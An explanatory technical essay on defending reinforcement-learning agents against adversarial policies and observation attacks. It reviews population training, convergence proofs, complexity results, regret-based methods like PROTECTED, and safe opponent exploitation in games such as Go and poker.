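In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) froze finished policies and trained new adversaries against them, which none of those StarCraft tests did. They used two much simpler games. Their defence trains one victim against n opponents that differ only in their random starting networks. The victim and its opponents take turns learning, and each trains for 25 million time steps. The defence therefore takes n + 1 times as much training as the victim alone. They usually trained five victims for each setting and attacked each victim with three new adversaries, which trained for up to 50 million steps.

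In a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, adversaries overtook victims trained by ordinary self-play after fewer than 15 million steps on average. Victims trained against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally took longer to overtake as the population grew. With 80 opponents, adversaries needed almost twice as many steps as they did against self-play victims, but each additional 20 opponents helped less.

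Training against 80 opponents takes about 2 billion more steps than self-play, but it added at most 15 million steps to the attacker's training. The defender therefore needed well over 100 extra steps for each step it added to the attack. Czempin and Gleave reply that a developer often has far more computing power than an attacker and can limit how many games anyone plays against the victim.

With longer training, adversaries eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. The adversaries' average results against the self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the better defence. However, some self-play victims were robust from the start and others were not, and attacks on the self-play victims were unstable. A better attacker might have kept its early advantage.

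The other game, Simple Push, takes place on a flat surface with two landmarks. One player, the defender, knows which landmark is the target, while the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The standard attack failed against self-play policies in this game. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which each player could send one of 50 symbols at every step. The symbols don't affect the rules or the rewards, and a perfect player would ignore them. With this channel, an adversary playing as the defender did almost twice as well against the self-play aggressor as the aggressor's normal opponent did. Attacks also worked with 100 symbols but not with 10.

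The channel gives an adversary something to manipulate without giving it any new power in the game. This is evidence that larger observations make policies easier to attack, and it is better evidence than the earlier comparison of humanoid and four-legged robots, whose bodies also differed.

A small population was enough to help here. Against aggressors trained with two or more opponents, an adversary trained for 25 million steps did no better than a normal opponent, and one trained for 50 million steps did only slightly better. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 worked no better than two, perhaps because Simple Push allows only a few strategies. These results are more encouraging than those of the CHAI run with five adversaries, but we can't tell from two simple games how the method would work for humanoid robots.

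In both games, population training made attacks slower to find but did not prevent them. Czempin and Gleave used only the original attack, so stronger attacks might have succeeded sooner.

### How large a population must be

The spinning-top account of real games, in which cycles are common among mediocre policies and rarer among strong ones, is a partial answer. Czarnecki and colleagues begin with an idealised game whose policies fall into *layers*. Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers.

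For example, suppose rock, paper and scissors each have a beginner and an expert version, and every expert version beats every beginner version. A learner that only has to beat its last opponent can cycle through the three beginner policies forever. If it has to beat both beginner rock and beginner paper, it has to find an expert policy, because no beginner policy beats both.

Suppose a population repeatedly replaces one member with a policy that beats all the current members. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the population reaches the top layer if at least one member starts above the widest layer and the population is at least as large as the highest layer any member occupies. If all the members start below the widest layer, the population has to be as large as that layer.

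The middle layers of a real game are far too wide for a population to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that players in a ten-minute game of StarCraft can exchange at least 36,000 bits before the result is settled, which allows for a cycle of 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ policies. It is therefore more practical to start training near the top, where fewer styles of play remain, as AlphaStar did by imitating people first.

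Experiments support the idea of a critical population size. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several games, started with a population of the weakest, and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while those above a certain size almost always reached the strongest programs. One member was enough in a game with no cycles, but no population was large enough in the Disc game, an artificial game made of cycles. Nobody can calculate the critical size for a large game in advance, because that would require searching the whole game, which would be enough to solve it.

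KataGo's losses show why this account is more useful for making a policy stronger than for making it robust. A novice beat the cyclic adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would beat the novice. If Go had strict layers, all three would have to be in the same layer, along with every player who beats the novice and loses to KataGo. That layer would include nearly every serious human player, and no population could cover it.

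Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version of the account for games without strict layers. They put all the policies that an equilibrium mixture uses into a first cluster, remove them, solve the remaining game to get a second cluster, and repeat. A policy that beats every member of one cluster must belong to a better cluster. But this ordering applies only to whole clusters, so a policy in a high cluster can still lose to a particular policy far below it. A population of strong players may therefore be enough to train another strong player without including the opponent that beats it. To find such an opponent, some members have to train only to beat the victim, as AlphaStar's exploiters did, however badly they play against everyone else.

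## Proofs of convergence and limits of computation

Double oracle provably finds a minimax policy, but it needs exact best responses, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee. Most training instead uses *gradient steps*, which are small changes to a policy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. Whether these steps lead to a minimax policy depends on the game and on how the two players take them.

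### Training in circles

Suppose the victim chooses a number x, the adversary chooses a number y, and the victim pays the adversary xy. The solution is x = y = 0, because a victim at x = 0 pays nothing whatever the adversary does. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step changes the numbers to

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x.

Squaring both lines and adding them shows that x² + y² grows by 1% per step, so the distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 in 100 steps. The players circle the solution about once every 63 steps, moving further out each time, because each player's step would help only if the other stood still. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it. If the players take turns, so that the adversary reacts to the victim's latest number, they orbit at a roughly constant distance.

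The same thing happens in matching pennies, where each player shows one side of a coin and one player wins if the sides match. If x and y are the amounts by which the players' chances of showing heads exceed ½, the matching player's expected payoff is 4xy. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) ran plain gradient self-play on this game for 5,000 steps and measured a final NashConv of 1.998, where 2 is the worst possible.

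### Averages and reference policies

The average of the players' positions can be much closer to the solution than their current positions. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, they are 1.64 from the solution after 100 steps, but their average position is 0.26 from it. In this example, the growing spiral would eventually move the average away from the solution too. In a game with finitely many policies, probabilities can't grow without limit, and with suitable step sizes the average approaches a minimax policy, much as it does in counterfactual regret minimisation.

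Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behavior. A developer could store every old network and draw one at random before each game, but most keep only the last one, so researchers want the last policy to converge. One way to achieve this is for each player to anticipate the other's movement by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the example, this shrinks the distance to about 0.6 of its starting value in 100 steps.

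Another remedy is to pull each policy towards a *reference policy*. A fixed reference stops the cycling but shifts the end point away from the solution. If each step in the example also moves the players 1% of the way towards x = 1 and y = 0, they settle about 0.1 from the solution. To avoid this, some methods use a snapshot of the current policy as the reference and replace it every K steps. Savcı's GARIP uses the running average of past policies. At its default strength, each step ends by moving the players 2% of the way towards that average. This changes the growth factor per step from 1.005 to 1.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.985, so the players spiral towards their average, which moves towards the solution.

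Savcı proves that GARIP converges in games small enough to write as a payoff table, if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every action. Convergence from any starting point is only a conjecture when the policy is pulled weakly toward its average, and it fails when the pull is strong. In larger games, a strong pull can make the policy and its average get stuck at the same bad policy. The proof also doesn't cover the neural network form of GARIP, which averages the weights of successive versions of one network.

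A reference that lags too far behind can also pull a policy back to old mistakes. A snapshot replaced every 200 steps is about 100 steps old on average, but its age peaks at 200. A running average with the same average lag has no such peak. In the Coin Game, a simple collecting game for two players, training collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with the snapshot and in none with the running average. Across all the settings Savcı tried, however, the two methods collapsed about equally often.

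Savcı then trained networks on four board games and measured how often a new attacker beat each frozen policy:

| | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed reference | Plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Connect Four** | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| **Othello** | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| **Animal Shogi** | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
| **Hex** | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess played on a 3-by-4 board, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and won 59% of its games against GARIP. Savcı argues that self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so the pull only hinders training. The training curves fit this explanation, since the attacker's win rate against plain self-play fell steadily from 52% to 28% in Animal Shogi but barely changed in the other three games. In Hex, no method produced a robust policy.

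One exception among four games is little evidence for a general rule. The attackers were also weak. They trained for only 400 updates, compared with 1,000 for most of the victims. If an attacker plays each colour half the time, a true best response at least breaks even, so win rates of 25% and 43% suggest that the attackers missed weaknesses in the victims.

### An adversary that learns faster

Defending a victim doesn't require the adversary's policy to converge. Suppose the victim controls x and the adversary controls y, both between −1 and 1, and the adversary switches to its best response before each of the victim's steps. The adversary chooses y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative, so the victim always steps towards 0 and then stays within 0.1 of it. The victim ends up almost unexploitable, even though the adversary keeps jumping between −1 and 1.

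Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove that this approach works in a class of Markov games. The attacker may have only partial control, like a hijacker whose commands get through some of the time. At each step, the other player follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its own original policy otherwise. Setting ε = 1 gives the attacker full control, as in the experiments with the runner and the blocker.

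They analyse two algorithms. In one, the attacker finds an exact best response and the victim then takes a single gradient step. In the other, both players take gradient steps, but the attacker's are much larger. For any accuracy δ > 0, Liu and colleagues prove that after enough rounds T,

average exploitability of the victim over the T rounds ≤ δ.

The guarantee covers the average over training, so the final policy may be worse. The algorithms therefore output one of the victim's policies from training, chosen at random. If the victim draws a new policy before every game, the resulting mixed policy has an exploitability of at most δ, because no single attacker can do better against the mixture than separate best responses do, on average, against the policies in it.

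"Polynomial convergence" means that the number of rounds, T, grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/δ, of the numbers of states and actions, and of 1/(1 − γ), where δ is the permitted error and γ is the discount factor. The powers can be large. In the proof with two step sizes, the attacker's step size is about δ⁴, the victim's is about δ⁸, and the bound on T is about 1/δ¹⁰. Halving the permitted error multiplies that bound by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

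With exact best responses, the paper gives a bound of 1/δ², which looks too low. One lemma in the proof bounds the victim's shortfall by a constant times the square of a gradient. But if the payoff rises with slope s, the shortfall can be s, which exceeds any fixed multiple of s² when s is small enough. Without the square, the same argument gives 1/δ⁴, which is still polynomial in 1/δ.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

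- The victim's policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and action.
- Games start, at least occasionally, in every state that the relevant policies visit. The *mismatch coefficient* measures how much more often play visits a state than starts there, and it must be finite.
- The algorithm knows the gradients exactly. Liu and colleagues expect the result to extend to gradients estimated from games.

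Together, the first two assumptions ensure that, against a fixed adversary, if no small change to the table improves the victim, no large change does either. If some states never came up, their entries would not affect the payoff, and training could stall while those entries still held bad actions. In Go, every game starts from an empty board, so the mismatch coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

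A neural network violates the first assumption, because changing one weight changes its actions in many states at once. Using a table instead isn't practical, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and so does a bound that is polynomial in the number of states. The runner's network in You Shall Not Pass has 380 inputs, and even if each could take only two values, the table would need 2³⁸⁰ rows, which is more than 10¹¹⁴.

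Liu and colleagues nevertheless tried the idea with networks in RoboSumo, where two many-legged robots wrestle. They trained victims for 30 million time steps against attackers with different degrees of control, then trained new attackers against the frozen victims for 20 million. These are the new attackers' scores, counting a tie as half a win:

| | Attacker controls 30% of steps | Attacker controls 70% | Attacker controls all |
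|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| **Defence trained at 30%** | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **Defence trained at 70%** | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| **Defence trained at 100%** | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Every defence helped against every attacker, and the most effective defence against each kind of attacker was the one trained against it. A score of 0.50 against full control is the best one could hope for if the two robots have the same body, because the game is then symmetric. But the attackers used PPO, which may have missed better attacks, and nobody then repeated the defence and the attack the way Tseng's team did in Go. The victims trained this way also held up better than those trained with equal learning speeds, self-play or fictitious play. This is good evidence that fast-learning adversaries help, but the theorem doesn't cover this experiment.

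A separate bound limits how much an attacker with partial control can affect any victim, trained or not. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the steps can change the victim's return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 20,000ε. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the attacker controls less than 0.5% of the steps.

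### PATROL

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer a proof meant to cover the kind of payoff neural networks produce. Their method trains K pairs of policies. In each round, every policy trains with PPO against the opposing policy in the population that is currently strongest against it. At the end, the method plays all the policies against each other and keeps the strongest for each side.

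The theorem is stated as a guarantee of convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium for any smooth payoff, even one with false peaks, with no limit on how long this takes. It can't hold for every smooth payoff, because some have no equilibrium. Suppose the victim picks a number x and the adversary a number y, both between 0 and 1, and the adversary's payoff is (x − y)² while the victim's is −(x − y)². If the numbers differ, the victim does better by matching the adversary's, and if they are equal, the adversary does better by moving away. No pair of numbers is therefore an equilibrium, so no method can converge to one.

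The proof goes wrong where it compares the current policy with the equilibrium, because it uses an inequality derived only for consecutive steps of training. The inequality also holds between distant policies if the payoff is concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's, but the theorem is supposed to hold without that condition.

The proof also assumes that K, which is 2 in the main experiments, is large enough for the population to contain a true best response to the final policies. A defender could rely on this assumption only after solving the problem of finding the worst adversary.

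One of Guo and colleagues' test games shows the difference between a local and a global solution. One player picks x to minimise x³ − 9x² − 2y²x³ and the other picks y to maximise it, with both numbers between −50 and 50. PATROL finds x = 6 and y = 0, which the paper lists as the equilibrium. The payoff there is −108, and no small change helps either player. But with y still at 0, the first player could lower the payoff to −147,500 by switching to x = −50.

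PATROL's results with neural networks are stronger than its proof. In You Shall Not Pass, its policy for the first player won 42% of games against self-play's second player and 24% against PATROL's. Self-play's first player won 18% and 14% against the same two opponents. Guo and colleagues then trained new attackers against PATROL's policies in six games, including StarCraft II. On average, the new attackers did no better than the opponents PATROL had trained alongside those policies. This would be expected near an equilibrium, but it could also mean that PPO explored much the same policies when training the new attackers as it had during the defence. The extra protection required a fairly modest increase in training time, to about 1.8 times that of self-play.

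Even a correct version of the theorem would guarantee only the equilibrium payoff, which might be a low win rate. Guo and colleagues also restrict their guarantee to games where both players move at once, so it doesn't apply to Go.

### From tables to features

Some theory extends beyond tabular methods. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) studies a learner that estimates the value of each pair of actions in each state, when the game's transitions may differ from those it saw in training. The paper's main complete result for large games assumes that these values are weighted sums of d known features, so the difficulty of exploring depends on d instead of the number of states. For more general functions, including neural networks, the guarantees hold only under further conditions that must be verified for each case.

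Their result limits regret, which here means how far the payoffs fall short of the game's value when the learner chooses policies for both sides. Zhou and Wei point out that low regret of this kind doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. For example, if both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, every game ends in a tie, whose payoff equals the game's value, so the regret is 0. But anyone who plays paper beats either policy every time.

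### How hard the problem is

For Go, there are proven limits on what even a cleverer algorithm could do without such assumptions. On any single board size, a computer could in principle store the answer to every position, so complexity theorists study *generalised Go*, on boards of n by n points for every n. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that deciding who can force a win from a given position is *EXPTIME-complete* under the basic ko rule, which forbids immediately recapturing a single stone to restore the previous position. This means the problem is as hard as any that computers can solve in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in n. This conclusion doesn't rest on any unproven conjecture.

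The theorem shows that no efficient method can handle every position on arbitrarily large boards. Many of the hard positions are artificial and would never come up in a sensible game. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a small network that plays perfectly from an empty 19×19 board.

Training a network is also difficult because the payoff depends on the weights in a complicated way. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) study two players who each adjust many numbers, one to lower a smooth payoff and the other to raise it. They prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists, even an approximate one, is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

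A more modest aim is a local solution, where neither player can gain much by small changes. At a suitable level of approximation one always exists, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding it is *PPAD-complete*. The standard problem of this type involves a huge network of one-way paths, in which each point has at most one way in and one way out. Given a point where a path starts, we know that the path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Researchers believe that no fast general shortcut exists, though nobody has proved it. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without relying on that belief, that any method that can only query the payoff's value and gradient at chosen points needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

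Their result about local solutions relied on letting one player's choice restrict the other's. Robot policies don't restrict each other this way, since two robots may share a floor, but the weights of the blocker's network place no limits on the weights of the runner's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) strengthened the result within that setting, showing that the problem can be hard even for payoffs as simple as xy if the two players face different restrictions. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) then removed the need for such restrictions, proving that finding a local solution is PPAD-hard even when each number the players choose can vary freely between 0 and 1.

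When one player trains alone, each small enough uphill step raises its payoff, so it can't return to where it started. Within a reasonable number of steps, it gets close to a point where no small change helps. With two opposed players, as Bernasconi and Castiglioni point out, no such quantity steadily improves, and the players can circle, as they do with the payoff xy.

These are worst-case results, so some method may still work well on any particular game. They don't contradict Liu and colleagues' theorem, because its assumptions exclude the hard cases. In a game small enough to write out as a payoff table, linear programming finds a minimax policy in polynomial time. A fast way to find local solutions would not be enough for a defence, because a completely different adversary could still win, as one did against the runner.

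### Is a perfect defence uncomputable?

Volodin's post goes further and argues that the perfect black box can't exist because finding a best response is *uncomputable*, meaning no program could do it in every case, however long it ran. Finding adversaries and defending against them would then be uncomputable too.

No procedure can find the best response to every opponent if opponents can be any program and games can last forever. Suppose a player can leave at the start and receive ½, or stay and wait while the opponent runs some program P, one step per turn. If P ever stops, the player receives 1, and otherwise it receives nothing. The best response is to stay if P stops and to leave if it doesn't. A procedure that found the best response to every such opponent could therefore tell which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

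Even in the waiting game, the minimax policy is obvious although the best responses are uncomputable, so the conclusion about defence doesn't follow. Leaving guarantees ½, and no policy can guarantee more, because P might never stop. Likewise, the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors guarantees an average of 0 against every opponent, including ones that no computer could run. The waiting game has no dominant policy because staying is better against one opponent and leaving is better against another, which has nothing to do with computability.

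The argument also depends on giving distant rewards full weight, as Volodin does. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after the first 459 steps contribute less than 1% of the largest possible return. A program could ignore the later steps and still find a nearly best response, as long as the opponent always produces its next move in finite time and has finitely many moves to choose from.

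In a finite game, everything is computable. A program can list every deterministic policy, calculate its payoff against the given opponent and keep the best. It can also check whether a dominant policy exists, or find a minimax policy by linear programming. Volodin suggests making the argument more realistic by building the programs out of neural networks, with the width of a layer serving as the machine's memory. But a network of fixed width has a fixed amount of memory, so if it runs long enough it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Another program can therefore determine whether it will ever stop.

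The remaining problem is the amount of computation needed. The runner's network has about 30,000 weights, and if the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are more than 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible runners of that size. No computer could list them all, so any practical method has to exploit the structure of the game. Volodin also notes that finding best responses is exponentially hard even with limits on computation. That is true for environments in general, but a particular game may be easier. For example, limit hold'em is far too large for a payoff table, but Cepheus still came very close to perfect play.

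## Doing well against opponents that are not the worst case

A policy designed for the worst opponent usually does worse than it could against everyone else, as the minimax kicker does against a keeper who always dives left. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, measured a similar loss in programs that sort pictures into ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. A program trained on ordinary pictures got 93.1% of them right, but none of the pictures that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. A program trained on altered pictures got 45.5% of those right, but only 79.8% of the ordinary ones. With these figures, the second program is more accurate overall only if the attacker alters more than about 23% of the pictures.

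### Attacks on what the victim observes

Much of the research on this trade-off concerns attackers who alter the victim's observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual model. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and shows the victim some state from a set B(s), typically the states within a small distance of s. The victim acts on what it sees, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state.

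Suppose a robot has to leave a room by a door that is equally likely to be at the north or the south end. A sensor reports which, and an attacker may swap the report. The robot gets 1 for going to the correct end and 0 otherwise:

| | Honest sensor | Swapped sensor |
|---|---|---|
| **Believe the sensor** | 1 | 0 |
| **Do the opposite** | 0 | 1 |
| **Toss a coin** | ½ | ½ |

The minimax policy is to toss a coin. This guarantees an expected payoff of ½, but that is only half of what is available when the sensor is accurate. In an ordinary one-player problem, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is not always true when an attacker alters the observations.

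They also prove that if policies have no memory, there may be none that is optimal from every starting state. The robot can guarantee 1 by always going north if the door is at the north end, or by always going south if it is at the south end, but no policy guarantees both, because the attacker can make the two rooms look the same. Memory can't help with the robot's first move, and Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, prove that policies with memory can face the same problem. However, if the problem is finite and the probability of each starting state is fixed, there is a policy with the best possible guarantee, and they give an algorithm for approximating it. They tested the algorithm on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

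Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They prove that if altering an observation never changes which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack from every state, so robustness doesn't require giving up performance when there is no attack. They argue that states where this condition fails are rare, and that their share of all states shrinks roughly as εᵈ, where ε is the largest change the attacker can make and d is the number of dimensions of the state.

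That estimate looks too low. Suppose a car's position across a road runs from 0 to 1, and it should steer right below ½ and left above it. An attacker who can shift the observed position by 0.05 can hide which action is best whenever the car is between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 10% of the road. Adding another dimension, such as speed, leaves the share at 10%. Mistakes near the boundary may do little harm, since both actions are about equally good, but a car trying to stay in the middle would spend most of its time there.

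Li and colleagues also offer an explanation for the fragility of trained networks. Training usually makes a network's average error small, but they construct a problem in which a network with a tiny average error still does badly at some point close to almost every state. Making the largest error small removes most of these points.

Zhang and colleagues' defence penalises a policy during training if its action probabilities change when the observation changes slightly. They prove that the return lost under attack is at most a constant times the largest such change. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the return can't exceed 100. The bound therefore exceeds the largest possible loss once the probabilities shift by more than about half a percentage point. In experiments, the method still made policies considerably more robust.

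### Regret

These defences choose one policy before meeting the attacker. A victim that plays many games can also adapt between them. If it plays policy πᵗ in game t and the opponent plays νᵗ, its regret after T games is

Regret(T) = max over π of Σ [J(π, νᵗ) − J(πᵗ, νᵗ)],

where the sum runs over the T games. Suppose a learner can keep its regret per game below ε, compared with the policies in some fixed set, whatever opponents it meets. Its average payoff is then at least

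(1/T) × Σ J(π, νᵗ) − ε

for every policy π in the set. This is a weak form of dominance. The learner does nearly as well as the best policy in the set, averaged over many games, but may do much worse in any one of them.

A policy can do well against opponents that are not the worst case even in games with conflicting best responses, where no strategy is dominant. A kicker who learns which way to shoot will eventually score on close to 90% of kicks against a keeper who always dives left. No keeper can hold that kicker's long-run average much below 78%, the value of the game.

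A policy with low regret can still miss opportunities, because regret is measured against the best single fixed policy. Against a keeper who alternates between diving left and right, always shooting right scores 80% of the time. A kicker who also scores 80% has no regret, even though one who noticed the pattern could score 90% of the time.

### PROTECTED

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to altered observations. Its method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies in advance and then learns which works best against the current attacker.

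The victim draws one policy at random before each episode and observes only the total reward. It credits that policy with the reward divided by the probability of drawing it, and credits the others with nothing. For example, a policy drawn 20% of the time that earns 0.6 gets a credit of 3, so its average credit per episode is 0.6, as it should be. The probability of drawing each policy then rises exponentially with its total credit. This rule is a standard one called EXP3. With K policies and payoffs between 0 and 1, it guarantees that

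expected regret per episode ≤ 2√(K ln K / T).

With five policies, the bound is about 0.18 after 1,000 episodes and 0.018 after 100,000. With 50 policies, it is still 0.88 after 1,000 episodes, which guarantees almost nothing. The set of policies therefore has to be small.

A small set of policies is useful only if it contains a good reply to every attacker. Liu and colleagues define the *gap* as the most that any policy outside the set could gain, against any attacker, over the set's best reply to that attacker. The victim's regret compared with all policies is at most the bound above plus the gap.

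To keep the gap small, PROTECTED adds policies one at a time. It trains each new policy together with an attacker that searches for the attack under which the new policy would improve most on the existing ones. An attack that ruins every policy doesn't help, because the new policy would do just as badly. If the search succeeds, no mixture of the earlier policies dominates the new one. Liu and colleagues prove that an exact version of this process reaches any desired gap after finitely many additions. The practical version relies on reinforcement learning, so it may miss a useful policy.

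They tested PROTECTED with five policies on four simulated robots, comparing it with three other robust training methods. One of these comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), and trains the victim and a network that alters its observations in turns. These are the average rewards, with the best result among the other three methods in each case:

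| | No attack: others | No attack: PROTECTED | Strongest attack: others | Strongest attack: PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper** | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| **Walker2d** | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| **Halfcheetah** | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| **Ant** | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED had the highest average in 19 of 20 comparisons when three other kinds of attack were included. It also did better when the attacker kept switching between attacking the Ant and not attacking it. Against a fixed attacker, the victim found its best policy within 800 episodes, much sooner than the theory guarantees.

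The comparison favours PROTECTED somewhat, because it can try five policies on the attacker while each other method has only one. Its training also takes about twice as long. Still, three policies were enough to beat the other methods against the strongest attack, so the set doesn't have to be large in practice. The big improvement on Walker2d without any attack is surprising, and suggests that some of the benefit comes from better policies rather than from adapting to attackers.

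No algorithm can efficiently give the same guarantee compared with every possible policy. For example, a victim might have to enter a code of 20 binary digits to open a lock. The attacker replaces every observation with the same blank screen, and the victim learns only at the end whether the whole code was correct. There are about a million (2²⁰) possible codes, so finding the right one takes about half a million episodes on average. With H digits, the number of episodes grows as 2ᴴ. Liu and colleagues' proof uses a similar lock, though as printed the same action is correct at every step, which would be easy to guess. The argument works if the correct action varies from step to step. They note that the result may not apply if the attacker can change observations only slightly and similar states behave alike, because the attacker could not then blank the screen.

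Even with unlimited episodes, a small set can't always contain a good reply. Suppose the robot faces a new door at each of H steps and can earn up to H points, and the attacker decides in advance at which steps to swap the sensor. Liu and colleagues prove that any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies has a gap of at least ¼. For small sets, the gap is much larger. With 100 steps and five policies, some pattern of swaps leaves the best of the five with at most about 59 points out of 100.

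### Exploiting weaknesses at a limited risk

A player who already has a guess about the opponent can decide how much to risk on it. In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a method for this, the *restricted Nash response*. The player assumes that the opponent follows a model μ with probability q and otherwise does whatever hurts most, and chooses the policy π that maximises

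q · J(π, μ) + (1 − q) · min over ν of J(π, ν).

In rock-paper-scissors, if the player suspects that the opponent always plays rock, the solutions are:

| Trust in the model (q) | Policy | Payoff against rock | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below ⅓** | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| **Between ⅓ and ⅔** | Paper ⅔, rock ⅓ | ⅔ | −⅓ |
| **Above ⅔** | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

Dropping scissors risks a third of a point per game to gain two thirds. Dropping rock as well risks another two thirds to gain only one third more, so it makes sense only for a player who is fairly sure of the model. In each row, no policy with an equally good worst case does better against rock, because the method would have chosen that policy for its higher total.

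Johanson and colleagues tried this in two-player Texas hold'em. Their policies still took advantage of the suspected weakness and were far harder to exploit than plain best responses. They also built a player that learned which of several such policies to use, much as PROTECTED does. This player did far better than one that chose among plain best responses.

A restricted Nash response can lose if its model of the opponent is wrong. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, 2015) examines when a player can exploit an opponent over many games and still guarantee at least the value of the game on average. This depends on whether the opponent can make mistakes, called *gifts*, that benefit even a player using a minimax policy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts because the even mixture earns 0 against every move, so any attempt to exploit an opponent puts the guarantee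 at risk.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses a point against everything. If it makes this move once, the player is a point ahead and can risk a point later. For example, the player could choose paper in the next game, and its expected total would still be at least 0 if the opponent played scissors. Ganzfried and Sandholm's best-known method keeps a running total of these gifts and never risks more than that total. It averages over the player's own random choices when calculating the total, so lucky draws don't count as gifts. In Kuhn poker, methods like this won by more against weak opponents than picking the most suitable minimax policy did, and they did much better than plain best responses against strong opponents that changed their play.

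### Adversaries with plausible motives

A developer can also leave out adversaries that nobody expects to meet. This is especially useful in cooperative games, where the worst partner refuses to work. *Rational policy gradient*, which considers only adversaries that would play well with some possible partner, shows the benefit in a small game. Two workers get 1 point each if they choose the same one of two meeting places and 0 if they don't, but the second can also refuse to work, which gives both of them −1. The first worker learns nothing from training against the worst partner, because every policy gets −1 from a refusal. Refusing is never a best response, so the method rules it out. The worst the adversary can then do is go to the other meeting place, and the first worker learns to toss a coin, which guarantees an average of ½.

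To enforce this restriction, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* trains the adversary only to do well with a special partner, the *manipulator*. The manipulator learns to play so that the adversary's policy is bad for the victim. In a coin-collecting game in which the players couldn't see each other, a victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against one of two such attacks. Of two victims trained with the method, one scored at least 0.72 against both attacks and the other at least 0.84. Ordinary adversarial training produced a victim that scored 0, because its training partner had learned to collect no coins.

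The restriction makes no difference in zero-sum games such as Go, where the most damaging adversary is always a best response to the victim's policy.

Ehrenberg and colleagues apply a similar idea to classifiers. Someone selling goods online may want a product to look more expensive, but hardly ever cheaper. They therefore train a classifier against the worst attacker from a set with plausible goals. In one experiment the attacker benefits only from making an animal look like a vehicle or the reverse. These are the percentages of pictures that each classifier got right:

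| Classifier trained on | No attack | Animal–vehicle attacks | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pictures** | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Animal–vehicle attacks** | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| **Any attack** | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Assuming the attacker had the narrower goal raised accuracy by about 5 points on ordinary pictures and 6 under the expected attack, but lowered it by 12 if the attacker would accept any mistake. When the attacker wanted one animal mistaken for another, or one vehicle for another, assuming that goal raised accuracy under attack by only about 3 points and slightly lowered it on ordinary pictures. Unrestricted attackers mostly cause mistakes of this kind anyway, so ruling out the others doesn't help much. Knowing the attacker's goal therefore helps most when the goal is hard to achieve.

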